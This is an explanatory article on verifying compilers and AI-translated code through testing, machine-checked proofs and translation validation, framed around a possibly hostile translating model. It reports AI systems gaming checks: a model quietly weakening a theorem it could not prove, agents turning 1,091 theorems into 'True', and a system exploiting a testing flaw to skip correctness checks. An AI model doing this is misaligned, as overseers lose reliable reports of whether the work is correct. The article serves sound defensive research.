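The clean runs are strong evidence against accidental bugs. If the repaired compiler mistranslated even one in 10,000 of the programs that YARPGen generates, the chance of 200,000 clean tests would be about two in a billion. But this evidence covers only the kinds of programs that a generator produces. For example, the 2011 version of Csmith never produced strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers.

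An attacker can choose a trigger so rare that random tests like these would almost certainly miss it. Thompson's compiler mistranslated only two programs, and a random generator has practically no chance of writing either one, so that compiler could have passed all 400,000 tests. Nothing suggests that Claude's C Compiler contains such a trigger, but these tests would have given the same results if it did.

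### Proofs written by AI

A proof also covers inputs that no tester would try, and code models can now write long proofs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 proved the correctness of one pass of CertiCoq, a compiler for the language of the Rocq proof assistant. Human experts had spent several months proving a closely related pass correct. With their proof as a template and guidance from an expert, the model produced about 7,800 lines of proof in about 96 hours.

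The kernel checks every step, so a user need not trust whoever wrote the proof, but the user must still know what it proves. At one point the model could not prove one part of the theorem, which concerned programs that never finish. It changed the statement to make it easy to prove and did not report the difficulty. The kernel could not detect this because the new proof was valid for the weaker statement. The change was discovered only during work on the top-level theorem.

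The same weakness appeared on a much larger scale when Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, moved the core of CompCert from Rocq to another proof assistant, Lean. One expert directed parallel agents running OpenAI models, and the work took about six weeks. The first audit found that the agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to "True", which is trivial to prove, yet the project still built without errors. After repeated audits and repairs, the agents proved all 4,908 recorded obligations. GPT-6-astra later spent 24 hours of working time improving the compiler and added three new optimisation passes with proofs.

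Agents also carried out the audits, so a user who suspected the model would want an independent check. That check could cover much less than the project's roughly 392,000 lines. The final theorem relates C to assembly language, so the user could concentrate on its statement, the definitions of the two languages, whatever those definitions rely on, and CompCert's usual unproved parts. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a similar division of labour for an entire system. In five weeks, one researcher directed AI agents to build a chain from application code through a verified compiler to a processor design sent for manufacture. Human attention went to the statements and designs, and no human reviewed the proofs.

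### Turning a model's translations into rules

CompCert's designers worked from a formal definition of their source language. Many translation jobs lack one, and Dai and colleagues know of no complete formal semantics for Fortran or Python. Their system, ForTress, extracts rules from a model's translations and proves as many of them as it can.

Each rule consists of a Fortran pattern, a guard that states when the rule applies, and the Python code to produce. A model, Claude Opus 5.5 in the experiments, proposes the rules and revises them when tests fail. A conventional program then applies the rules to translate the source without calling a model, so the same source and rules always give the same output. If no rule fits, the program reports the gap and the model must propose a new rule.

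The researchers used 193 rules to translate 105,631 lines from 15 scientific software packages, and the output of the Python versions matched the original bit for bit in every test. For 14 of the packages, rules developed on the others covered more than 90% of what was needed. Model usage cost $960, compared with $1,721 for direct translation.

The rounding example shows that a rule can pass tests and still be wrong, so ForTress also audits its rules. The model writes a statement in Lean that a rule preserves meaning whenever its guard holds, then tries to prove or refute it. It produced a checked refutation of the original ANINT rule, using the input 2.5, and proved that the repaired rule rounds every real number correctly. The wrong rounding had changed three computed values from −4 to 4 in Quantum ESPRESSO, a package for simulating materials.

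Human experts check that the Lean definitions match the two languages and that each statement describes the rule the translator uses. Without these checks, a model could prove a statement about a rule that the translator never applies.

Of 188 audit records, 121 have a checked proof, including 41 that rely on additional assumptions. The other 67 need a larger model of the languages, assumptions about outside code, or further refinement. The proofs treat numbers as exact, so they do not cover rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic.

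Dai and colleagues designed ForTress to deal with mistakes, and its results do not show how well it would work against a model that deliberately proposed bad rules. But it gives a suspicious user a fixed set of rules to inspect instead of a new translation each time. Where a rule has no proof, or where a model translates the code directly, the user still has to check the output.

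## How does translation validation work?

In translation validation, a separate program called the validator tries to prove that the translated program is a refinement of the original. If it succeeds, the user can rely on that translation even if the translator gets others wrong.

### From SIGNAL to GCC

Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed the method in *Translation Validation* (1998) as an alternative to proving compilers correct. They objected that any change to a compiler, however minor, means redoing the proof, which discourages people from improving the compiler.

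Their own validator compared programs in SIGNAL, a language for systems that continually react to inputs, with the C code a compiler generated from them. One example program reads a number, counts down from it to 1, and then reads the next number. In SIGNAL, all statements apply at once in each step, whereas the C version runs them one after another in a loop. Midway through the loop, the C variables can hold values that match nothing in the SIGNAL program. The validator therefore compares the two at a single point near the end of each pass through the loop. It proves that they agree at the start and that if they agree at one step, they agree at the next, which means they always agree.

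Pnueli and colleagues split the validator into two parts. A complicated analyser looks for a proof and writes it down, or else produces a counterexample, a case where the two programs behave differently. A much simpler checker then goes through the proof. They wanted this checker to be almost "verifiable by inspection", so that users would not have to trust the analyser.

*Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) applied the method to an unmodified GCC. The validator compared GCC's internal version of a program before and after each compiler pass, and Necula ran it while GCC compiled itself and the Linux kernel, more than 8,500 functions in all. The validator took about as much effort to build as a single compiler pass.

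No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Necula's validator used rules of thumb to guess what GCC had changed, and raised a false alarm when it could not verify a correct change. False alarms were rare for most optimisations, but for some they occurred in about 10% of functions. The validator detected a known bug in GCC's loop unrolling, but raised three false alarms on the same 100-line program.

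### Two programs, one question

Many later validators leave the search to an SMT solver, a program that takes a logical formula and looks for values that make it true. Spinale (2025), in *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story*, explains how to put the question to a solver. In outline, the validator does the following:

1. It turns both programs into formulas in the same notation, with symbols in place of particular inputs. A function that adds 1 to its input and then multiplies by 3 becomes (x + 1) × 3.
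2. It states what refinement requires: given matching inputs, the translated program's results must be ones that the original allows.
3. It asks the solver for an input that breaks this requirement.
4. It reports the outcome. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the translation is correct. If the solver finds one, that input is a counterexample. If the solver runs out of time or memory, or the program uses a feature the validator cannot model, there is no answer.

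The solver analyzes the formulas rather than trying inputs one at a time, because a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible values.

### What a translation may change in LLVM

The exact requirement depends on the language. The best-studied case is the intermediate language of LLVM, which compilers for C, C++, Rust, Swift and other languages use as a stage between source code and processor instructions. LLVM's optimisers rewrite programs in this language to make them faster. Lopes and Regehr point out in *Alive2 Part 1* that compilers often change what a program means, but in allowed ways. A validator that insisted on exact equivalence would therefore reject many correct optimisations.

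Most of this freedom comes from undefined behaviour, which LLVM divides into two kinds. Immediate undefined behaviour, such as dividing by zero, removes every guarantee about what the program does. Deferred undefined behaviour only makes one result meaningless, and LLVM calls that result *poison*. Any arithmetic that uses poison gives more poison, but this is harmless unless the program needs a real value, for example to choose which branch to take. The behaviour then becomes immediately undefined. Poison lets a compiler calculate something early, for instance before a loop starts, without knowing whether the calculation will be valid or even needed.

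Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, state the resulting rule in three cases. A translated function refines the original if the following holds for every input:

| If the original function… | …then the translated function |
|---|---|
| triggers immediate undefined behaviour | may do anything |
| returns poison | may return poison or any other value, but must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour |
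| returns an ordinary value | must return the same value, and must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour |

If the original never has undefined behaviour, this is the same as equivalence. For functions that write to memory, the validator must also compare the resulting memory contents in a similar way.

### An example in 8-bit arithmetic

An 8-bit signed integer is a whole number from −128 to 127. Suppose a function takes such a number x and returns whether x + 1 > x, and an optimiser replaces the calculation with "true". Whether this is correct depends on what happens when x is 127, because 128 is outside that range.

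On most processors the sum wraps round to the other end of the range, so 127 + 1 gives −128. If the language defines addition this way, the original function returns "false" for 127, since −128 is not greater than 127. The optimised function returns "true". An ordinary value has changed, so this is not a refinement. The validator asks the solver whether there is an x for which

(x + 1 > x) ≠ true

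and the solver returns x = 127.

C instead leaves signed overflow undefined. LLVM can express this with the "nsw" ("no signed wrap") flag on the addition, which makes an overflowing sum poison. For x = 127 the original function now returns poison, so the optimised function may return anything, including "true". The solver only has to check the other 255 values, and it finds no failure among them, so the replacement is a refinement.

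The reverse replacement would be wrong. If the original function returned "true" and the translated one calculated x + 1 > x with the flag set, the translated function would return poison instead of "true" for an input of 127.

### Alive2

*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) introduced the validator that LLVM's developers now commonly use. The validator uses the Z3 solver to compare a function before and after optimisation, and needs no changes to LLVM. At the time, LLVM had about 2.6 million lines of C++, far too many to prove correct.

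The researchers first ran Alive2 on LLVM's own tests, about 36,000 of which cover this kind of optimisation. These tests seldom failed when the developers ran them, because most only compared the optimiser's output with expected text, which could itself be wrong. Alive2 reported 121 violations of refinement, 15 of which came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests that were bound to fail under it. The researchers reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which had been fixed by publication.

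One of the bugs shows how easily a programmer can miss undefined behaviour. LLVM rearranged the sum of four 8-bit numbers, a + b + c + d, into (a + c) + (b + d), which needs fewer instructions, and kept the "nsw" flag. The order makes no difference in ordinary arithmetic, but it does here if the numbers are 100, −100, 100 and −100. The original stays within the 8-bit range and returns 0, while the new version starts with 100 + 100, which overflows and gives poison. The fix dropped the flag from the new version.

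Other violations exposed disagreements about the language itself. LLVM's manual did not say exactly how poison should affect *select*, an instruction that picks one of two values. At least five definitions were possible, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones. A validator needs a single definition, so Lopes and colleagues had to help LLVM's developers agree on one.

### Where Alive2 gives no answer

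Alive2 handles a loop by copying out its body a fixed number of times. It checks only the runs that finish within that bound, so it misses any error that takes more repetitions to appear. Lopes and colleagues tested Alive2 on 36 known LLVM bugs, chosen at random from other people's reports, and it missed seven. One involved a loop that had to run about 65,000 times, and another involved an infinite loop. Alive2 missed the other five because it makes a simplifying assumption about memory.

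Alive2 also works only with numbers of a fixed size, so a proof for 8-bit numbers does not cover 16-bit ones. This is a serious limit for someone who wants to prove an optimisation correct in general, but it matters less when checking a particular program, where every number already has a fixed size.

The solver can run out of time on large or complicated functions. In 2026, Liao and colleagues found that Alive2 timed out on 10 of 30 correct transformations that had no loops and used fixed sizes.

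Whole programs are harder to validate than tests. Lopes and colleagues compiled five programs, including the database SQLite and the compression tool gzip, and LLVM's optimisers made about 24,400 changes to their functions. Alive2 proved 5,364 of these changes correct and found 84 violations, mostly from a single faulty transformation. It reached no verdict on more than three-quarters of the changes, because it ran out of time or memory on 5,934 and another 12,840 involved features it doesn't support. Allowing the solver five minutes instead of one increased the number of proofs by less than 5%.

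A proof from Alive2 also depends on Alive2's own code, the part of LLVM that reads programs, and Z3. While building Alive2, its developers found six bugs in Z3 that could make it give wrong answers. Unlike the analyser that Pnueli and colleagues described, Alive2 does not write out a proof for a small checker to confirm.

### Checking LLVM's output for ARM processors

Alive2 compares two programs in the same language, but the last stage of LLVM, the back end, translates the intermediate language into instructions for a particular kind of processor. The back end is itself a large optimising compiler. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues, 2025) presents arm-tv, a validator for the back end for 64-bit ARM processors, which run billions of phones.

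arm-tv translates the ARM instructions back into LLVM's language and then uses an extended version of Alive2 to compare the result with the original. Translating back takes extra work because processor instructions are usually better defined than LLVM's. For example, dividing by zero returns zero on an ARM processor but is undefined in LLVM. Going from LLVM to ARM is a legitimate refinement, but when translating back, arm-tv has to add explicit checks so that the recovered program also returns zero.

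Between April 2022 and July 2025, Berger and colleagues found 45 previously unknown bugs that made LLVM produce wrong code, and 39 have been fixed. One of them affected programs that change one byte in a block of 16. If a program asks for a position beyond the end of the block, LLVM's rules make the contents of the block meaningless but do not allow any other memory to change. The ARM code wrote the byte at that position anyway, even if the memory there belonged to something else. An attacker who controlled the position might have been able to exploit this. As far as anyone knows, nobody planted the bug, but a saboteur would want a flaw like it. The validator found it by comparing the program before and after translation.

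Most of the 45 bugs came from running arm-tv on randomly generated or altered programs. The researchers found none in the SPEC CPU 2017 benchmarks, a standard collection of realistic software, but arm-tv could not check much of that code. Even with ten minutes of processor time per function, it timed out on 40% of the benchmark functions, compared with 3.1% of the functions in LLVM's tests.

The validator can be wrong too. In one case, two modes of the ARM back end used different rules for passing a true-or-false value to a function, and arm-tv had been built on one of them. LLVM's developers settled on the other, so the researchers had to change arm-tv. They also worry that they have overlooked some of the conventions that separately compiled code must follow, since no complete list exists.

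Another weakness is that arm-tv uses LLVM's own optimiser to simplify the recovered programs before comparing them. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that this adds a massive amount of code to the trusted computing base. An earlier version avoided this, but was more complicated and harder to debug. Their choice is reasonable for finding accidental bugs in the back end, but less so for a user who suspects that someone has tampered with LLVM.

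### The seL4 kernel

Work on seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what all other software may do), shows most clearly that a validator can replace trust in a compiler. Researchers had already proved that the kernel's C source code met its specification, using more than 200,000 lines of proof. The proof covered only the source code, so a faulty or subverted compiler could still have produced a kernel that violated the specification.

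In 2013, Sewell, Myreen and Klein extended the guarantee to the compiled kernel in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*. They tried CompCert, the verified compiler, on the kernel's source, but its proof and theirs used different proof assistants and different definitions of C. Any mismatch between the definitions would have left a gap in the guarantee, so they instead compiled the kernel with unmodified GCC and checked its output.

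They started with the same mathematical version of the C source code that the earlier proof used, and with the machine code in the executable. A tool converted the machine code into mathematical functions and proved each conversion accurate, using a detailed model of ARM processors that Myreen and a colleague had tested against real hardware. They then translated both sides into a simple common language and used two SMT solvers to help prove refinement one function at a time.

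The seL4 tool had to handle loops differently from Alive2. For a loop that can run any number of times, the tool looks for a relation that should hold between the two programs' variables each time they return to the start of the loop. It then proves by induction that the relation holds for every repetition. Spinale explains that the part of the tool that looks for these relations does not have to be trusted, because a separate part checks its output.

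Sewell and colleagues proved the translation correct for every function that the source-code proof had covered. The C code was about 9,500 lines long, and the compiled kernel had 11,736 instructions. They left out the hand-written assembly code and some direct communication with hardware, which the original proof had also omitted. They achieved the complete result at GCC's first optimisation level, which made the kernel 15–20% slower than the usual second level. At the second level, they could handle most loop-free functions.

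This took GCC out of the trusted computing base. Murray and Sewell (2013), in *Above and Beyond*, said that people building on seL4 could now get system-wide guarantees "without needing to trust their kernel or compiler". They must still trust the processor model and the validation tools. The original result relied on highly optimised solvers, and *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) reported work towards reducing the need to trust these tools.

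The guarantee also has to be kept up to date. According to Spinale, by September 2025 the tool needed work to catch up with changes in both seL4 and GCC, and a rewrite was under way. The new proof checker was finished, but the proof search was not. Using a validator avoids having to redo a proof of the compiler each time the compiler changes, but the validator may still become unable to handle a newer compiler's output.

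### Why the translator does not need to be trusted

Pnueli and colleagues noted that their method compares a compiler's input and output "independently of how the output is generated". They had in mind compilers that are frequently revised, but the same property makes the method attractive for checking a translator that may be hostile. The verdict depends only on the two programs and the validator, so it is the same whether GCC, a person or a code model produced the second program, and whatever the intent behind it.

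Choosing a rare trigger does not help a saboteur either. Berger and colleagues point out that validation, unlike differential testing, accounts for every possible run. For example, the second password that Thompson's login program accepted would be a counterexample. This holds only for runs within the validator's bounds, and only if the validator does not depend on the suspect translator.

Even a suspect translator can help with the proof. Lopes and colleagues describe validators that accept hints from the compiler about what it changed. The hints do not have to be correct, because the validator checks them. A false hint may prevent the validator from finding a proof, but it cannot make a wrong translation pass.

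A validator cannot always reach a verdict on a function. Alive2's designers aimed for no false alarms, since developers looking for accidental bugs would soon ignore a tool that kept raising them. Someone guarding against sabotage has the opposite priority and should treat every function without a verdict as unchecked. That could leave many functions to check by other means, perhaps more for a code model than for a compiler, because a code model can reorganise a program in ways that nobody has written rules for. By contrast, Pnueli and colleagues could find proofs automatically because they knew how their compiler arranged its output, and Necula's validator used rules chosen to match what GCC does.

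## How well can AI-translated code be validated?

Researchers can now prove most short AI translations correct for a few dollars each. Larger translations still depend on tests and on assessments by other models, which establish much less. The studies measured accidental mistakes, and as far as anyone knows, none of the translating models was trying to hide a backdoor. The results therefore show what each check can establish, but not how often it would catch deliberate sabotage.

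Most of the work is on translating C to Rust, a newer language designed to prevent memory errors like the one behind Heartbleed. The table lists the checks from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|
| Compiling | The translation is valid code in the new language |
| Existing tests | The two programs agree on the inputs somebody thought to test |
| Differential fuzzing | They agree on many automatically generated inputs |
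| A model's opinion | A model looked for differences and reported none |
| Bounded or symbolic checking | They agree on every input within certain limits |
| Full proof | The translation refines the original on every valid input, however long it runs |

### Compiling and existing tests

A translation that compiles may still be wrong. In *HEIMDALL*, Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026) had four coding agents translate 51 C programs to Rust. Each agent worked until its translation compiled and it judged the two programs equivalent. All 204 translations compiled, but the researchers' checker confirmed only 35 as equivalent. Some of the others were probably harmless, since about a quarter of the equivalence failures across the whole study came from storing the same information in a different place.

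Tests catch more, but only in the behavior they exercise. *RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) used four models, including GPT-4o, to translate five C projects, and found 20 functions with subtle bugs. When the existing tests for two of the projects were run on the translated code, they exposed only one of the subtle bugs, which gave wrong results for every input.

The project's tests missed a bug in a function that reads the first character of a text, which may take up several bytes. If the bytes are invalid, the C function returns an error code and the first byte. The Rust version returned the same error code but a half-decoded value instead of the first byte, because the model had left out one assignment. The tests checked the error code but did not check the byte.

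Many functions have no tests. *MATCHFIXAGENT* (Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one earlier translation tool gave no verdict on 584 of 1,346 translated functions. Such tools fail when no test covers a function or when the software for running two languages side by side crashes.

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese company, announced that its AI CUDA Engineer could make programs for graphics processors 10 to 100 times faster. The company soon acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the testing code that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases.

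### Differential fuzzing

Differential fuzzing is differential testing with large numbers of automatically generated inputs, so nobody has to think of the revealing case in advance.

Comparing programs in two languages by fuzzing is awkward. The fuzzer has to build each input in both languages, and some outputs, such as memory addresses, differ between correct programs. A fuzzer that is not restricted to valid inputs may also report differences that could never occur in practice, for instance after passing a function an array with the wrong length.

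Bai and Palit tried Fluorine, an earlier translation tool that uses differential fuzzing, on their 20 buggy functions. It detected one bug and could not finish running on the other 19 functions, mostly because it did not support their input types. This result is more evidence about Fluorine's engineering than about fuzzing in general. Bai and Palit also argue that fuzzers would struggle to find the text-decoding bug because they don't take text encoding into account. That seems too pessimistic, since nearly one in ten random two-byte strings should trigger the bug, provided the fuzzer compares the returned byte as well as the error code.

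Practical fuzzers cannot find certain other bugs. For example, one AI translation discussed below fails only on a string more than four billion characters long.

### A model's opinion

A model can compare programs written in almost any two languages, and it can compare functions that no test covers. But its approval shows only that it reported no difference, and a user who distrusts the translating model may have similar doubts about the model that compares the programs.

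MatchFixAgent, built by Ibrahimzada and colleagues, has a model separately compare six aspects of the original and translated functions, such as their control flow, library calls and error handling. A coding agent uses the resulting reports to write and run tests in both languages, and another agent gives the verdict. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a verdict took about five minutes and cost $1.22 on average.

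The researchers tested MatchFixAgent on 2,219 pairs of functions from 24 projects. It gave a verdict on 99.2% of the pairs, compared with 71.6% for four earlier tools. Where both MatchFixAgent and the earlier tools gave a verdict, they agreed 72.8% of the time. The researchers examined 145 of the disagreements by hand and found MatchFixAgent right in 88 (60.7%). If those cases are typical, MatchFixAgent was wrong about roughly 11% of the pairs on which both gave a verdict, not counting any on which both were wrong.

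The tests and separate analyses seem to improve accuracy a great deal. A single agent using the same model without them had 42.3% lower accuracy on average. That figure may overstate MatchFixAgent's advantage, because the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched a verdict that both MatchFixAgent and an earlier tool had reached.

*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2025) studied how easily small edits mislead a model that judges whether two programs are equivalent. Its benchmark, CETBench, starts with solutions to programming-contest problems and makes up to five small edits to a pair of them. Each type of edit has a harmless version and a harmful one. For example, renaming a variable everywhere is harmless, but missing some places breaks the program. The researchers ran the contest's tests to confirm which edits had changed a program's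 behaviour.

Small models had the most trouble when a harmful edit was the only difference between two programs. Mistral-7B detected almost none of these edits, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B detected 30.5%, GPT-4o detected 81%, and GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, detected 93%. Newer models may well do better, but the edits were random rather than chosen to deceive a reviewer.

GPT-5.1 also made the opposite mistake, recognising two different correct solutions to the same problem as equivalent only a little over half the time. Such errors waste a user's time but do not let a bad translation through.

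A correct verdict can also come with a wrong explanation. When Oza and colleagues read the models' reasoning, they found many cases where a model correctly called two programs different but cited a harmless difference in method and missed the error. A developer who fixed only what the model flagged would leave the error in place. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its score at spotting harmful edits to identical programs from 81% to 65.5%.

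### Bounded and symbolic checking

Like Alive2, symbolic execution turns a program into formulas. It produces one formula for the result of each path through the code. The number of paths can grow very quickly, so most tools limit how much they explore.

VERT, an earlier C-to-Rust tool, first converts the C program to Rust mechanically so that it can compare the model's translation with a program in the same language. It then tries random inputs and finally uses bounded model checking, as Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) describe in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*. Bounded model checking considers all inputs within set limits, which in their experiments included at most 14 repetitions of each loop.

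RustAssure, a tool by Bai and Palit, symbolically executes a C function and its Rust translation, then compares the resulting formulas as graphs. If the graphs are identical, the functions return the same results on the paths explored. In one bug it found, the C function always updated a setting when given a valid record, but GPT-4o's translation did so only if the old value was not zero.

GPT-4o produced Rust that compiled for 158 of the 176 functions in the five projects, and 72% of the values those functions returned had identical formulas. A mismatch does not always mean a bug, because equivalent formulas can look different. In the two projects the researchers checked by hand, about 86% and 88% of the reported differences were genuine. RustAssure also leaves some code unexplored, reaching between 72% and 96% of the Rust instructions depending on the project and model.

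Heimdall, from Dasu and colleagues, works on eBPF programs, which run inside the Linux kernel to monitor or filter activity. Linux accepts an eBPF program only if it can verify that the program will finish, which makes these programs unusually suitable for symbolic execution. Heimdall compares the compiled C and Rust versions, using a solver to check whether their return values, stored data or reported events can differ.

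With Claude Opus 4.6 as the translator, Heimdall showed 109 of 115 translated programs to be equivalent to their originals, averaging $3.04 and 17.7 minutes per program. Three of the remaining programs were partly verified and three were too complex. Heimdall's feedback also improved the translations. On a set of 51 programs, six of Opus 4.6's translations passed every check without the feedback, and 50 passed with it.

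These results depend on Heimdall's assumptions that every call to a kernel helper function succeeds and that memory the program has not yet filled contains zeros. The researchers chose these assumptions so that a Rust translation could correct common C mistakes without counting as different. As a result, the guarantee does not cover what a translation does when a helper call fails.

A difference between the programs can also reveal a fault in the original. Heimdall found nine bugs in the C programs, including two that leaked kernel memory addresses that Linux hides from attackers. The developers have fixed eight of them. When the two versions differ, Heimdall uses a model to classify which one is at fault. If the result is the C program, Heimdall stops and reports the problem to the developer instead of approving the translation.

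Heimdall explicitly treats the translating model as untrusted. Heimdall's verdict depends on the symbolic executor and the equivalence checker, including hand-written models of 56 helper functions. However, Heimdall does not consider programs written deliberately to break the tool, which a subverted code model might write.

### How R2C2 proves a translation

R2C2, which Kim and colleagues presented in November 2026, is meant to produce a full refinement proof, with no limit on loop repetitions. This is difficult because no mathematical definition describes C and Rust in the same terms, and the two languages often store the same data differently.

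For the first, R2C2 compiles both programs to LLVM's intermediate language, which already has a formal definition. For the second, it uses "common abstractions". A C program may store a list as a bare array with a separate length, while the Rust version uses a record that contains the list's length and location. R2C2 treats both as representations of the same list. It also describes each library function by its effect on that list, so it can match C's and Rust's sorting functions even though they take different arguments.

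The validation then proceeds in four steps:

1. An AI agent matches the arguments of the C function with those of the Rust function.
2. An ordinary program compiles both functions and writes out the theorem, together with the parts of the proof that are the same for every translation.
3. A second agent writes the part of the proof that is specific to these two functions.
4. The kernel of the Rocq proof assistant checks the whole proof, and R2C2 confirms that the agent has not added assumptions or left gaps.

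One example is a function that reports whether a list contains a duplicate. The C and Rust versions both copy the list, sort the copy and compare each number with its neighbour. To show that the two loops agree, the agent needs a statement that is true at the start of every repetition. Here, the statement is that when the C loop is at position *i*, the Rust loop is at the pair that begins at position *i* − 1. Both loops therefore compare the same two numbers, and they either stop together with the same answer or continue together. This argument works for a list of any length.

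Rocq checks the proof, so users do not have to trust the agent that wrote it. Models writing compiler proofs have sometimes weakened the theorem they were supposed to prove, but R2C2's proof-writing agent can edit only its own proof files. The agent that matches the arguments has more influence because its choices become part of the theorem, so a suspicious user should check those choices.

If the agent decides that the theorem is false, it must supply an input on which the programs differ. R2C2 then runs both programs on that input and rejects the counterexample if the C version has undefined behaviour.

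### What R2C2 found

Kim and colleagues tested R2C2 on 519 C programs from VERT's benchmark, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had translated to Rust. They also ran VERT and RustAssure on the same translations.

| Tool | Accepted | Reported a difference | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2C2 | 486 | 26 | 7 |
| VERT | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure | 147 | 74 | 298 |

An acceptance from R2C2 is also stronger evidence that a translation is correct, because the other two tools check only some of the possible runs. VERT reported counterexamples for 120 translations that R2C2 had proved correct, and all 120 were false alarms. More than half arose because VERT gave functions invalid inputs.

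Only three of R2C2's 26 counterexamples showed a wrong translation, and neither of the other tools produced a valid counterexample for any of the three. In one, the C program stores the length of a string in a 32-bit number. For a string of 2³² + 3 characters, that number wraps round to 3, so the C program copies three characters and continues. The Rust program tries to process the whole string and crashes.

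The other two differ only when the computer runs out of memory. C's allocation function then returns a special value, whereas the Rust code crashes. The researchers note that some users would accept this difference, because the Rust code is idiomatic and the situation is rare. The three errors are real, but few users would ever encounter them, so GPT-6 Sol's translations of these short programs were almost perfect.

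The 23 false alarms arose because R2C2 compares compiled code. In all of them, the C source had undefined behaviour, usually an integer overflow, but the C compiler had given it a well-defined meaning. The Rust version behaved differently from the compiled C, but in a way the C source allowed. A person therefore has to review each counterexample.

With GPT-6.1 Sol writing the proofs, R2C2 took an average of 23.3 minutes and cost an average of $2.91 per translation. The medians were much lower, at 13 minutes and $1.09, because a few slow, expensive programs raised the averages. The worst, which had three nested loops, took over five and a half hours and cost $44.31. On seven hard programs, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were faster than GPT-6.1 Sol but cost more than twice as much.

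### The limits of R2C2

The benchmark programs are short, averaging 13.3 lines with a maximum of 154, and R2C2 handles programs with a single public function (one that other code can call). Kim and colleagues chose the data types and library functions that R2C2 supports based on what this benchmark used. R2C2's 94% success rate would probably be lower on unfamiliar code. The seven failures all involved unsupported features, including data structures that refer to themselves, such as linked lists.

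The guarantee also depends on R2C2 having a correct definition of LLVM's language and correct descriptions of the library functions. It holds only if the translation avoids Rust's "unsafe" features, which switch off some of the language's protections. It extends to the C source and the final executable only if the compilers are correct too. The researchers specified by hand which inputs were valid for each program, and the proof covers only those.

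The one larger example tested was the QOI image format's reference software, which has 312 lines of C and four functions. R2C2 proved that the translated functions for reading and writing image files were correct, but the proofs took 12.6 and 7 hours respectively.

QOI also required R2C2 to reason about files. R2C2 records each file operation, such as opening or reading, as an event, and the C and Rust programs must produce matching events. This can be too strict. If the C program reads a file in several pieces and the Rust program reads it at once, the proof fails even if both obtain the same data. Kim and colleagues present QOI as a demonstration and do not claim full support for input and output.

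### Trivet and Alive2

AI-written proofs can also help validate the compiler optimisations that Alive2 checks. Trivet, which Liao and colleagues presented in September 2026, tries to prove that a change to an LLVM function is correct while also looking for a counterexample. An ordinary program divides the proof into cases, completes the routine ones, and leaves specific gaps for GPT-5.5 to fill. The Lean proof assistant checks the resulting proof or refutation.

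Trivet settled 147 of 148 cases, proving all 74 correct changes and refuting 73 of the 74 incorrect ones. The remaining case replaced a loop that adds *x* to a total *n* times with the multiplication *x* × *n*. This is incorrect when *n* is zero and *x* is poison, LLVM's marker for a meaningless value, because the loop returns zero without using *x*, whereas the multiplication returns poison. GPT-5.5 used up its five attempts without finding a counterexample that Lean accepted.

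Because of Alive2's limits, the researchers compared the two tools directly only on changes that had no loops and used fixed-size numbers. Trivet proved all 30 of the correct changes, including the 10 on which Alive2 timed out. One of those 10 was the claim that dividing a 32-bit number by another, rounding down, and multiplying the result by the divisor never gives more than the original number. Alive2 was still running after two hours, while Trivet proved the claim in under six minutes.

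This is probably because Alive2's solver breaks arithmetic down into operations on individual bits, which takes a lot of computation for multiplication and division. A model can use ordinary algebra instead. But the comparison overstates Trivet's advantage for everyday use, since the researchers chose half of these 30 cases to be difficult for Alive2. On the other half, Alive2 took less than a second per case and Trivet typically took nearly eight minutes.

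Dividing the proof into cases in advance increased the number of correct changes without loops that GPT-5.5 proved from 47 to all 60. It also reduced the average cost of proving those same 47 from $13.23 to $1.47. Trivet still handles only integer calculations and one simple kind of loop, and it cannot yet check code that reads or writes memory.

### The size of real translation projects

Real translation projects are much larger than R2C2's benchmark, whose 519 programs total about 6,900 lines. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how one engineer supervising Claude had translated Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from about 535,000 lines of the language Zig into Rust in 11 days.

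R2C2's technical limits may be a bigger obstacle than cost to proving a translation of that size correct. R2C2 accepts only C, needs a description of every library function a program uses, and cannot handle linked data structures or most file operations. Software like Bun uses linked data structures and file operations throughout. At R2C2's average of about 22 cents a line, the proof would cost roughly $117,000. That is probably too low, since QOI took about twice as long per line as the benchmark programs did.

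MatchFixAgent is the only one of these tools with results from projects on a similar scale. The 24 projects in its benchmark total more than 900,000 lines, although it checked their functions one at a time. Kim and colleagues suggest that R2C2 could also validate a larger program by checking each pair of public functions separately, but so far they have done this only for the two public functions in QOI.

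## What can pass validation and still be malicious?

A validator shows that one program refines another, given a definition of what each program does. A malicious program can still pass if the original was malicious too, if the original reaches undefined behaviour, if it does harm through something the validator does not compare, or if the proof checker has a flaw. Researchers have documented all these gaps, mostly by studying accidents, and each has at least a partial remedy.

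### Backdoors already in the original

If a login program accepts a secret second password, a correct translation must accept it too. A validator would reject a translation that left the backdoor out.

That rejection can be useful because it gives somebody a reason to check the original, as Heimdall's comparisons did for several C programs. But if a translation copies the fault exactly, nothing draws attention to it.

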